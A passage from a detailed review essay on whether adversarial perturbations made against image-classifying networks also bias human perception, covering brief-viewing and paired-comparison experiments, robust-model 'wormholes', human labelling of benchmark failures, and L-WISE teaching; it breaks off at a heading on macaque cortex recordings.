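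They also put a simulated retina in front of each network. Human vision is sharp at the centre of gaze and blurrier further out, so a network may be fooled by fine detail near the border of a picture that a viewer cannot see. The simulated retina blurred each part of the picture by an amount calculated from measurements of macaque vision, the size of the picture on the screen and the viewer's distance from it. An attacker who computes the gradient through this layer gains nothing by changing detail the blur removes.

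Thirty-eight people took part, and most were tested on more than one pair. In each trial, a person looked at a cross, saw a photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions) and then ten random high-contrast patterns for 20 milliseconds each, and pressed one of two buttons. The patterns, called masks, cut short the brain's processing of the photograph. The perturbation budget was 32 of the 255 brightness steps, eight times the leaderboard's budget for ImageNet. Changes of that size were visible on the screen.

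There were four kinds of picture:

| Condition | Picture | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | A cat | How often people err anyway |
| Adversarial | A cat with a perturbation towards "dog" | Whether the perturbation causes more errors |
| Flipped | The same cat with the same perturbation upside down | Whether any change of that size and texture would do the same |
| No right answer | An aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" or "cat" | Whether the perturbation pulls answers towards its target |

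The flipped perturbation has the same size and nearly the same statistics as the original, but its details no longer line up with the photograph, so it rarely fools networks. On two test networks outside the group of ten, the original attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while flipped perturbations changed the answer on no more than 1.5% of pictures. One of the two networks had an early form of adversarial training, and the attacks fooled it at least as often as they fooled the other.

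Most people were also less accurate with the adversarial pictures:

| Pair | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than on flipped ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Averaged over all trials, the difference from the flipped pictures was clear for cats and dogs and for the vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes. In the paper's most striking example, four of six people called an altered picture of a spider a snake, compared with one of four for the unaltered photograph. That is too few people to conclude much.

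The flipped control does not settle why people erred. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that many perturbations disrupted the edges of objects. A perturbation that lines up with a cat's outline could hide the cat without adding anything dog-like, and flipping the perturbation upside down would move the disruption somewhere less important. The condition with no right answer avoids this problem, because hiding an aeroplane gives someone who must answer "cat" or "dog" no reason to prefer either. People still chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs. In this condition, the budget was slightly larger, at 40 steps, and the pictures had to fool only seven of the ten networks.

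The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, where people also answered fastest, and weakest for the vegetables, where they answered slowest. It was reliable among quick answers but not among slow ones. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that a successful perturbation made people more confident, though three pairs are too few to say much about the ordering. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, asked whether some errors came from pressing the wrong button, since the assignment of classes to buttons varied between sessions. Elsayed and colleagues explain in the published version that labels were shown beside the buttons and that people practised with feedback first. Accidental presses should in any case be equally common with flipped and unflipped perturbations.

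In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that people erred 4 to 9 percentage points more often with adversarial perturbations than with flipped ones (95% confidence interval). The paper's Experiment 1, which produced this result, is the 2018 experiment. The 38 participants and the numbers for each pair are the same, and according to the data statement, Elsayed and colleagues first presented it. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence, not a finding and its replication. The interval may be a little too narrow, because the analysis appears to treat the 91 scores, one per person and pair, as coming from 91 different people.

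### Why the exposure was so short

With unlimited time, people almost always label a photograph of a cat correctly, so it is hard to measure whether a perturbation weakly biases them towards "dog". When they see a photograph for only 63 milliseconds, they make mistakes even if it is unaltered, so a weak bias can change some of their answers.

Elsayed and colleagues also wanted human vision to work more like their networks, which pass signals only forwards, from pixels to class scores. The visual cortex has many more feedback connections than forward ones. Feedback takes time, so a short exposure followed by masks limits how much it can contribute.

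They reported that people with unlimited time generally gave the original label. They suggested that feedback in the brain may make people more robust, or that people may remain vulnerable, but to attacks that nobody can build on networks without feedback. A simpler possibility is that a longer look gives the viewer more evidence of the cat, which is by far the stronger signal, so the weak perturbation rarely decides the answer. The experiment used only two exposure times, 63 and 71 milliseconds. One of the conference's reviewers suggested varying the limit, and testing many exposure times would show how the effect fades.

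Veerabadran and colleagues later ran an untimed version of the cat and dog task online with 50 people. The error rate was 13.5% with adversarial perturbations and 8.9% in the comparison condition. The participants and screens differed from those in the brief-viewing experiment, so the results are not directly comparable, but the gap of 4.6 points is within the range found with brief viewing. Brief viewing therefore does not seem necessary for an effect at a budget of 32. Veerabadran and colleagues take the untimed result as a sign that some of the original effect may come from perturbations covering important parts of the picture.

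### Comparing two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller perturbations and gave people as long as they wanted to look at the pictures before answering. They showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. If both versions show the same omelette, only the perturbations can systematically affect the choice.

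They limited the perturbations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps and built them using six networks. During the attack they repeatedly rotated, shifted and rescaled the picture at random, so the result would depend less on each participant's screen and seating position. Each person completed 104 trials, including eight with an obvious answer, such as choosing the more cat-like of a cat and a dog. The researchers excluded people who failed these checks.

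The three experiments differed in what they compared:

| Experiment | The two versions | People | Choices in the predicted direction, beyond the 50% expected by chance | What else might explain the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points | One version is sharper |
| 3 | An omelette pushed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points | One version looks more distorted |
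| 4 | An omelette pushed towards "cat", and the same omelette pushed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points | People interpret the odd question differently |

Experiment 4 is the most convincing because the researchers asked about both classes, in alternating blocks of trials, and people's choices depended on the question. Someone who prefers the sharper or more distorted picture should choose the same one whether asked about cats or trucks. Confusion over what it means for an omelette to look like a cat would add random variation, which would weaken the effect rather than create it. For Experiment 3, a further control showed that the adversarial versions did look more distorted than the mirrored ones, but people were not choosing on that basis.

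The effect grew with the budget and appeared for every class tested. Even at a budget of 2, it was statistically reliable in all three experiments. In Experiment 4, people at that budget chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials. A neural network that had played no part in building the perturbations chose it on 85.3%, a margin over chance about 18 times as large. A person who detected the difference on 4% of trials and guessed correctly on half of the rest would score 52%. For the network, the corresponding detection rate is about 71%. Nobody knows whether people's choices work like this, and the bias could equally be a slight tilt on every trial. Inattention also pulls scores towards 50%, though Veerabadran and colleagues consider it a minor factor.

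Detecting such a small bias took hundreds of people. Each person had 96 real trials, 24 at each budget. If someone guesses on 24 trials, their score typically varies by about 10 percentage points around 50%, which hides a 2-point bias. Averaging over 389 people reduces that variation to about half a point, small enough for the bias to show. The effect can therefore be reliable across the group without the people who show it noticing.

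Several checks support the finding. A few unusual pictures do not account for it, and more noticeable perturbations did not have more influence. Pictures that affected the test network more also tended to influence people more, but the rank correlations were only 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 (1 would mean the same ordering). The network's response is therefore a weak predictor of which pictures will sway people.

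Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the simulated retina in their 2018 design was important, partly because of a single cat picture that already looked rather like a dog. Veerabadran and colleagues also used a retinal layer in their later experiments, but found no reliable sign that it greatly increased the bias.

### Convolutional and self-attention networks

The ten networks in the 2018 study were convolutional. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture and combines local patterns into larger ones, a design loosely inspired by the visual cortex. Self-attention networks, which include vision transformers, divide the picture into patches and combine information from all of them at every stage, a design with no obvious parallel in the visual cortex. If people and networks respond to the same perturbations because convolutional networks are built like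 the brain, perturbations made against self-attention networks should influence people less.

Veerabadran and colleagues found no such disadvantage. They trained convolutional and self-attention networks on the same data, to almost the same ImageNet accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%), and used each kind to make perturbations for a version of Experiment 4. People chose in the predicted direction 51.5% of the time with the convolutional networks' perturbations and 52.5% with the self-attention networks'. Both figures were reliably above chance but not reliably different from each other.

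In Experiment 5, 396 people compared perturbations made with convolutional networks to perturbations made with self-attention networks. They saw two versions of the same photograph, one of each kind, both perturbed towards the same class with a budget of 16, and chose the one that looked more like that class. People favoured the version from the self-attention networks by 10 to 13 percentage points, the largest effect in the untimed comparisons.

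This experiment is harder to interpret than Experiment 4, however, because both pictures were perturbed toward the same class. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges and followed the outlines in the photograph more closely, and people tended to choose the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges (a correlation of 0.16). They may have found that picture more cat-like, or preferred whichever picture seemed to contain more structure. Asking a separate group which picture looked more like an unrelated class would help distinguish these explanations. Veerabadran and colleagues did rule out differences in overall brightness and contrast. They also found that the self-attention model relied somewhat more on shape, choosing shape over texture in 46.9% of test cases where the two conflicted, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional model.

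Their general conclusion is that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. The results fit this, since two quite different designs produced perturbations that influenced people. The results also fit the argument by Srinivas and colleagues that good classifiers respond to changes found in real photographs, though here only a small part of an ordinary model's perturbation would need to resemble those changes.

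### Guessing the machine's label

The paired comparisons reveal an effect that would not show up if people simply named what they saw. Lepori and Firestone argue in *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2022) that people cannot explicitly report much of what they know through perception, so an insensitive test may misjudge how much they share with a machine. But a more sensitive test may also give people hints, and a dispute about another kind of adversarial image was largely about how much such hints helped.

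In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people about a machine that labels pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. In the first four experiments in the table below, the pictures were abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had altered until AlexNet confidently labelled them as familiar objects. AlexNet labelled one orange-yellow blob a "bagel". The researchers who created the patterns had described some of their images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

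Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and calculated how often people agreed with it on average:

| Experiment | Pictures and task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
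| 1 | Patterns: the machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 2 | Patterns: the machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 3a | Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b | Patterns: "What is this?", with the same 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 4 | Coloured static: match one of eight pictures to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | Altered handwritten digits: choose another digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
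| 6 | Photographs with a small patch of noise: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 7 | Three-dimensional objects with altered surfaces: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ widely in Experiment 3. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels for 48 pictures would match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. Random guessing would give about 26% of people two or more matches and about 37% exactly one, so about 45% would count as agreeing with the machine. The observed 88% and 90% are far higher, which is good evidence that the patterns are not meaningless. Yet none of the 335 people in the experiment's two versions matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

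Agreement also varied greatly between pictures. One pattern labelled "chainlink fence" looked like a chainlink fence. For about three quarters of the patterns in Experiment 3, people's most common answer differed from the machine's label. Dujmović and colleagues concluded that people were making educated guesses from features such as colour and curvature. They tested this in five experiments of their own, with about 200 people in each.

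In their first experiment, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and changed only the wrong answers people could choose. For a glowing orange curve that AlexNet had labelled a "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Random alternatives are easier to reject, since few objects resemble such a curve. People agreed with AlexNet 49.8% of the time with random alternatives, but only 28.5% with the competing ones, which was slightly but statistically significantly above the 25% expected by chance. AlexNet had been more than 99% confident with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, including the competing ones.

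The second experiment used different patterns for the same ten labels. A separate group of 100 people picked the best and worst of five patterns for each label. Participants then agreed with the network well above chance on the best patterns and below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. In the third experiment, participants choosing among ten labels agreed with the machine about 26% of the time on patterns made for ImageNet networks, but stayed near the 10% chance level on patterns made for a network that reads handwritten digits.

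The fourth experiment comes closest to an ordinary adversarial attack. Dujmović and colleagues started with random pixels and changed them along a network's gradient until the network was more than 99% confident in a class. Salvatore and colleagues later used a similar method to sample perceptual manifolds. People saw three of these pictures from Dujmović and colleagues along with photographs of the target class, and had to choose the picture that contained the object. They performed at chance, and did not do reliably better on any single picture. So pictures made this way from ordinary models looked like noise even to people who were trying to find an object in them.

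This is consistent with the small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found. Dujmović and colleagues made each picture to fool a single network, whereas the perturbations in the 2023 study had to fool six at once and still work after rotation and rescaling. The more requirements an attack must meet, the less it can exploit the quirks of one network. Elsayed and colleagues had already found that a perturbed cat looked less like a dog when they used fewer networks. Viewers in the paired comparisons also chose between two versions of the same photograph, which is a much more sensitive test.

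In their fifth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People picked that label clearly more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were competing ones. Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class when the noise is visible, the attack transfers well, and the attacked system is as accurate as people. The result with random alternatives supports a weak version of this conjecture, but the patterns evidently resembled other objects at least as much as the one the networks chose.

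The choice of materials made disagreement more likely in this experiment. One of the researchers removed any pattern that really depicted its label, and the team chose the competing alternatives using people's written descriptions of what the patterns looked like. Firestone, who reviewed the paper for the journal eLife, raised a similar objection to the first experiment, that the researchers had used their own judgement to choose tempting wrong answers and then found that other people were tempted. In the published exchange, he also argued that he and Zhou had set out only to refute the claim that the patterns were totally unrecognizable, and that even the reanalysis supported their case. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that the two measures suit different questions and withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound". But they replied that the 2019 paper also contained stronger claims, including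 "surprisingly universal agreement", which average agreement does not support.

Most of the disagreement disappears once the two designs are interpreted separately. Offering people random alternatives can show that a picture carries some information about the machine's label. Testing whether that information is enough for a person to single the label out requires competing alternatives, and it usually is not enough. Both groups accept that people often rely on superficial resemblances. They differ more over what a failure means. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda, but they attribute this to the limits of the human eye and of display screens rather than to how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that other attacks fool networks by changing an object's colour or pose, and that people see these changes clearly but still do not mistake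 the object for something else.

### Whether this is an illusion

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues reported "a new class of illusions" shared by networks and the brain. The effect of brief viewing is systematic, as an illusion must be, and it pushed people toward a particular answer even when none of the options was correct. But illusions usually persist, whereas most people identify the cat when given more time, so misreading a photograph after 63 milliseconds is more like misreading a road sign from a fast car than like seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal.

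The bias in the paired comparisons persists under unlimited viewing and grows with the perturbation budget, but it doesn't come with a false percept. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, write that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and that people still see the original object clearly. They suggest that images perturbed toward "cat" evoke some slight cat-related activity in the brain, but the experiments measured only choices. The predicted choice also isn't clearly a mistake. If one of two omelettes contains slightly more of the statistical patterns typical of cats, it is reasonable to choose that one when asked which is more cat-like.

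A small effect could still reflect a real illusion, since a very weak one would also produce choices close to 50%, and people can act on perceptual signals too faint to notice. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, treats even a bias of 2 to 3% as a reason to worry about manipulation. But strengthening a weak Müller-Lyer figure eventually makes the difference in length visible, while strengthening these perturbations had no comparable effect. Even at a budget of 16, people shown one altered picture at a time rarely gave the wrong class. In the untimed test at a budget of 32, people named the right animal about 86% of the time.

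Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, also found that the categories people report are highly stable under small perturbations from ordinary models, but much less stable under those from robust models. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), however, reports that common attacks do fool people, and contrasts this with the 2018 finding that people with enough time mostly resist. Its pictures had fooled state-of-the-art networks, and it treats many of them as no longer fitting their original label. On that reading, people who give the new label are correct. Both studies used the labels people gave rather than paired comparisons, so neither confirms or contradicts the 52% figure.

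Zhou and Firestone suggest that their participants were judging what the images resembled, and a cloud can resemble a dog without appearing to be one. People can distinguish these two judgements, while a classifier has to give its best label either way. The people who chose the more cat-like omelette were judging only resemblance, and could barely detect it. Their choices are evidence that people and ordinary networks share a weak sensitivity to the same patterns, but "illusion" is too strong a word for it.

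## Do perturbations made with robust models sway people?

Perturbations made against ordinary models usually shift people's choices by only a few percentage points. Perturbations of similar size made with robust models can change which animal most people report seeing, and looking somewhat longer makes little difference. It is then harder to say who is wrong, because if everyone calls the altered picture a dog, the perturbation may have turned it into a picture of a dog.

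### Nine animals and four networks

Gaziv and colleagues made their perturbations with four versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The versions differed only in training. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The task had nine possible answers: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. For each photograph, the researchers made one untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one for each of the other categories.

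They concentrated on L2 budgets up to 30. Spread evenly over a picture, a budget of 30 changes each value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance. Random noise of size 30 hardly affects people, raising their error rate from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement to the conference version of the paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Researchers had generally assumed that people's answers were stable under any change this small.

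The 119 participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In each trial, a person saw one picture for 200 milliseconds, then a blank grey screen for another 200, and then nine labelled buttons whose positions changed every time. No masks followed the picture, and people could take as long as they liked to answer. Ten trials per session showed a blue circle or triangle, which an attentive person should always name correctly. Errors on these trials gave an estimate of γ, the share of trials on which that person answered at random, and the researchers corrected the other results for it:

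```
corrected rate = (measured rate − γ/9) / (1 − γ)
```

On average γ was 4.9%, which would turn a measured rate of 57.6% into 60%, so the correction does not create the effect.

People chose a category other than the original in about 90% of answers when the perturbation had size 30 and was made with the model trained at a budget of 3. When the perturbation had a target category, people chose it about 60% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary model changed very few answers and did not steer people towards the target.

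The 60% rate of choosing the target is stronger evidence than the 90% rate of missing the original category. If a perturbation merely made the animal unrecognisable, people guessing among nine buttons would miss the original category 89% of the time, so the 90% figure could arise without the image looking like any other animal. Guessing would produce the target only 11% of the time. People who still recognised the original animal would choose the target even less often, about 1.5% of the time, since an error rate of 11.6% would be spread over eight wrong categories.

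The researchers also tried blending each photograph with a real photograph of the target category. At a budget of 30, blending moves the picture only about a quarter of the way to a typical target photograph, and people chose the target no more often than they did with unaltered pictures. Changes made with the robust model's gradient therefore affect people's choices much more than equally large changes made by blending.

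The effect did not depend on the particular photographs. People chose the target 51% of the time when the researchers started from photographs of the same animals from a different source, and 55% when they started from arbitrary pictures, including smartphone photographs. Starting from coloured static gave 70%, but this figure is harder to interpret because static contains no animal to compete with the target, people could not answer "nothing", and the pictures for some targets were often unconvincing.

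The method also worked for categories outside the original nine, such as koala and octopus, though less well on average. For these, the researchers moved the network's internal response towards its average response to 60 photographs of the new category. They also had some success with combinations such as frog and bird, where a perfect result would split the answers evenly between the two.

### How much robustness works best

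To compare the models, Gaziv and colleagues found the smallest budget at which people chose the target more than 10% of the time:

| How the researchers made the change | L2 budget needed |
|---|---|
| Robust model, training budget 3 | 9 |
| Robust model, training budget 10 | 11 |
| Blending with a photograph of the target | 47 |
| Robust model, training budget 1 | 196 |
| Ordinary model | Not reached in the range considered |

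The model trained with a budget of 1 did worse than simple blending. Yet Tsipras and colleagues trained with the same budget and judged by eye that attacks of size 40 were often convincing. Viewers who did not know the target were evidently harder to convince, though the two studies used different photographs and training runs.

Raising the attack budget used in training did not keep improving the results. Perturbations from the model trained with a budget of 10 swayed people in much the same way as those from the model trained with a budget of 3, but they had to be larger. This fits Srinivas and colleagues' finding that too much robustness makes a network less sensitive to meaningful changes. Three training budgets are too few to locate the best value.

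Models trained under L-infinity produced significantly weaker targeted changes than those trained under L2, so the 60% figure may not apply to the L-infinity models that lead the best-known leaderboards. All four networks had the same architecture, so architecture alone does not explain the contrast with ordinary models. *MAME* (2025), which describes a method for altering images in response to viewers' judgements, reports a similar contrast. With the same settings, a robust ResNet-50 produced clear changes to a picture while an ordinarily trained one did not, particularly when the changes came from the network's higher layers.

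### Comparing people with a second network

An attack built with a network's own gradients will affect that network more than it affects a person. Gaziv and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of each model from a different random starting point and tested it on the perturbations built with the first. This way, the perturbations were designed for neither the second copy nor the human participants.

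The ordinary model's perturbations fooled its second copy at budgets where people hardly noticed any difference in category. Most of this gap disappeared with the robust models. At a training budget of 3, perturbations typically had to be about twice as large for people as for the second copy to cause the same rate of disruption.

Even this comparison favours the network. The second copy has the same architecture and training photographs as the first, so the two probably share some peculiarities that people don't have, which could explain part of the twofold difference. A robust network with a different architecture and different training data would allow a fairer comparison with people.

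The effect is still surprisingly large, although recordings from monkey visual cortex had given the researchers a reason to expect it. They describe the perturbations as "wormholes", short paths between pictures that people place in very different categories. They do not know whether such a path exists from every picture to every category, or whether robust models would find it if it did. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that perturbations can transfer between two systems because the systems partly correspond, even if their category boundaries differ.

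### Longer exposures

Elsayed and colleagues suggested that the brain's slower feedback might protect people from perturbations. If so, perturbations made with robust models should disrupt people less when they look at the images for longer.

Longer viewing did little to reduce the disruption. In the supplement's viewing-time experiment, people saw a selection of the untargeted perturbations at a budget of 20, for between 17 and 800 milliseconds. The rate of disruption was largely the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds, and unchanged or modestly higher at the shortest exposures. Because 800 milliseconds is long enough for feedback in the brain and a few eye movements, brief viewing cannot be the main reason people gave the wrong category.

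The result also bears on a second suggestion by Elsayed and colleagues, that unhurried people might be vulnerable only to attacks that nobody can build with networks that lack feedback. ResNet-50 has no feedback connections, yet the researchers could build effective attacks with it once they had trained it to be robust.

However, the experiment used only untargeted perturbations, and if a perturbation has erased an animal, people won't see it however long they look. Repeating the test with targeted perturbations and no time limit would be more informative, because it would show whether people who see a dog at first glance still see one after looking longer.

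### When people share a leading model's mistakes

The perturbations in the animal experiments were large compared with those in standard robustness tests. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard allows each pixel value to change by at most eight brightness steps, and its most robust model still misclassifies 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues, who built that model, examined all 2,629. Three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled each attacked picture and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

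On average, people were 25% less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered ones. The paper's figures imply that they still gave the original label for about 64% of the attacked pictures. GPT-4 gave it for 44%.

The researchers counted a picture as valid if two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were not. The invalid ones were of two kinds:

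- **Deceptive pictures**, 39% of the invalid ones, clearly showed an object of the wrong class. The model and a majority of the people made the same mistake.
- **Ambiguous pictures**, the other 61%, showed no clear object.

About 284 pictures, or 11% of the model's failures, were deceptive. This is good evidence that a leading robust model sometimes fails as people do, even at a perturbation budget that researchers chose because it was supposed to leave the class unchanged. But in 72% of the failures, the original class was still visible enough to count as valid, so people usually don't share the model's mistakes in a standard test.

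Bartoldson and colleagues argue that no model can score 100% because the benchmark keeps a picture's original label even when the attack has changed the picture so much that the label no longer fits. Excluding the 727 invalid pictures raises their own model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. If people had correctly labelled all 7,371 pictures that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. From hundreds of training runs, the team had separately predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however large the models and datasets became.

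The match between the two limits is suggestive, but the human limit is based on three labellers, all members of the research team. It also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attacks targeted the network. The paper acknowledges that people might do worse under attacks aimed at them.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a more informal case. Fort attacked a stronger version of the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence with the same limit of eight brightness steps, then showed a lecture audience two of the successful results and a short list of possible classes. Most people agreed with the model's classification of a picture of a house as a road and a picture of the sea as a mountain. Two selected pictures cannot show how common this is, especially for a defence that still failed on most attacked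 images. Fort asks whether such cases should count as failures at all, and the same question applies to the deceptive CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Using the same method to teach people

The gradient used to attack a model can also be used to help people recognize images, by changing each image to raise the score of its correct class. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) did this with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and photographs of 16 kinds of animal. People who saw each photograph for 17 milliseconds correctly named 75% of the unaltered photographs and 84% of those with an enhancement of L2 size 20. Three standard tools for adjusting light and contrast had no significant effect on accuracy, although they changed the photographs more.

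The model's score for the correct class also predicted which unaltered photographs people would find difficult. A photograph that people classified correctly had a higher score than one they misclassified about 72% of the time. Earlier methods predicted difficulty less accurately.

The researchers then tested whether enhanced pictures could help novices learn to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. In most of the experiments, the categories had random Greek names that gave no clues. Each person answered 128 training questions with feedback and then 40 test questions without it. The test photographs were always unaltered and randomly chosen.

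The full method, L-WISE, combined two kinds of help. It enhanced the pictures, with a budget that started at 8, halved after each block of 16 questions and reached zero after the sixth. It also began with photographs that the model rated as easy and gradually allowed harder ones. For moths and skin lesions, the researchers tested each kind of help separately, both in order and shuffled:

| Training | Moths: test accuracy | Moths: minutes of training | Skin lesions: test accuracy | Skin lesions: minutes of training |
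|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 47% | 14.0 | 38% | 13.5 |
| Enhancement, gradually reduced | 58% | 11.8 | 45% | 13.1 |
| Enhancement, shuffled | 53% | 15.1 | 39% | 13.3 |
| Easy photographs first | 49% | 13.9 | 44% | 11.5 |
| Easier photographs, shuffled | 58% | 12.6 | 45% | 11.0 |
| Both kinds of help (L-WISE) | 60% | 11.1 | 47% | 10.5 |

L-WISE increased people's margin over chance by 58% for moths and 72% for skin lesions, where chance was 25% in both tasks, and by 33% for colon tissue. Training was 20% to 23% shorter in all three tasks, with the same number of questions. Most groups had only about 30 people, and people trained with the full method were not significantly more accurate than those trained with gradually reduced enhancement alone.

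Practice with pictures enhanced using a robust model's gradient helped people recognise real, unaltered moths. The enhancements must therefore have drawn attention to real differences between the species or removed distractions, because practice should not have helped if they had added only quirks that fool both networks and people. In one species, for example, they enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings.

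The enhancements can also mislead. With large budgets, pictures of benign moles tended to become smooth, uniform blobs. This makes the contrast with melanoma clearer but hides how varied benign moles are. Most of the skin images came from people with pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that enhancement could pass this bias on to learners.

### Was the viewer fooled, or did the picture change?

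If a perturbation makes everyone call a photograph of a cat a dog, human labels can't show that people are wrong. Elsayed and colleagues warned in 2018 that anyone who fooled people with unlimited time to look would need a better standard of truth than those labels. The robust-model experiments have made that problem much more pressing.

Benchmarks use the label of the source photograph. This requires no viewers and gives a definite verdict, since any answer other than "cat" is wrong if the source photograph shows a cat. But this standard must fail once the changes are large enough. With a budget of about 130, someone could typically replace the cat photograph with a real photograph of a dog, and the source label would still be "cat". The noise experiment shows that a random change of size 30 leaves the animal visible, but not that every change of that size does. A norm only adds up differences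 between pixels, so it can be the same for a change that hides the animal and one that leaves it visible.

Another standard is the label people give when they have plenty of time. Under this standard, a wrong label given after a 63-millisecond glimpse counts as a mistake, which seems right. But a lasting error shared by everyone could never count as one. The standard also implies that the deceptive CIFAR-10 pictures have changed class and that the model labelled them correctly.

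Even unhurried viewers do not always agree on what a picture shows. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used networks that were not specifically robust, and an image generator, to make handwritten digits halfway between two readings, such as 3 and 7. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. For close to 80% of the pictures, at least four fifths of the answers fell on one or both of the two intended digits, and people disagreed to some extent on more than half of the pictures. The researchers then tuned models to individual participants and made digits that two particular people were meant to read differently. This worked more often than a random baseline.

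Being wrong about the physical scene is not enough to make something a visual illusion. If a cat sat in front of the camera, someone who concludes that a dog sat there is wrong about what happened. Someone fooled by a photograph into which an editor has pasted a dog is also wrong about the scene, yet they see the dog in the picture correctly, and nobody would call this a visual illusion. Elsayed and colleagues also note that an altered picture probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene, so there may be no scene to check it against.

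Classical illusions avoid this difficulty because people can check them by measurement. Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, proposed limiting the word "illusion" to systematic departures from simple measurements with instruments such as rulers, light meters and clocks. A ruler shows that the Müller-Lyer lines are the same length, and a light meter shows that the patches in simultaneous contrast reflect the same amount of light, but no instrument measures whether a picture shows a dog. A light meter would only show that the pixels in the altered photograph had changed, which is what the viewer responded to.

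Illusions can involve something as complex as recognising an object. In Gregory's best example, the inside of a hollow mask looks like a normal, outward-facing face, even to someone who knows that it is hollow. The viewer can measure or feel the mask's depth, however. The difficulty with the altered photograph is that it has no hidden shape that would show it to be a cat after all.

Tyler (2022), in *The Nature of Illusions*, defines an illusion as an experience that the person having it can verify as aberrant. If no check is available, he considers the experience neither true nor illusory. Comparing the altered photograph with the original would not provide that check, because it would show that someone had changed the picture but not that the new one isn't a dog.

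The strongest perturbations, then, are better described as changing the picture's class than as fooling the viewer. The teaching experiments support this, because the same procedure can add or strengthen features that really do distinguish one category from another. The discovery by Gaziv and colleagues is still important, because it shows that surprisingly small changes can move a picture from one human category to another, and that robust models can find these changes while ordinary models cannot.

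Some of these pictures might still contain measurable illusions. For instance, faint texture could make people see a continuous outline of a dog's ear where the pixels contain only a few fragments of an edge, much as they see the sides of a Kanizsa square. Researchers could test this by asking people to trace the outline or match the brightness on either side of it, and comparing the answers with the pixel values. Gaziv and colleagues asked people only which animal they saw.

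## Recordings from monkey visual cortex

When a viewer calls an altered cat a dog, the perturbation may have changed the signals in the viewer's visual system, or it may have left them nearly the same but still changed a close guess. The viewer's answer doesn't show which happened, but electrodes in the brain can help because they record the signals directly. Recordings from macaque monkeys show that changes too small for people to notice can alter neurons' responses, and that images made with robust models control those responses better than images made with ordinary models.

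Most of the recordings come from inferior temporal cortex (IT). IT is the last stage of the ventral visual pathway, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition. Neurons there respond to complex features, and their combined activity carries information about which object is in view. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) loosely compares IT to a network's last layer before the class scores. An electrode often picks up several neurons, so researchers usually refer to a recording site rather than a neuron. They count the site's spikes, or electrical pulses, between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appears.

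### How small a change a site responds to

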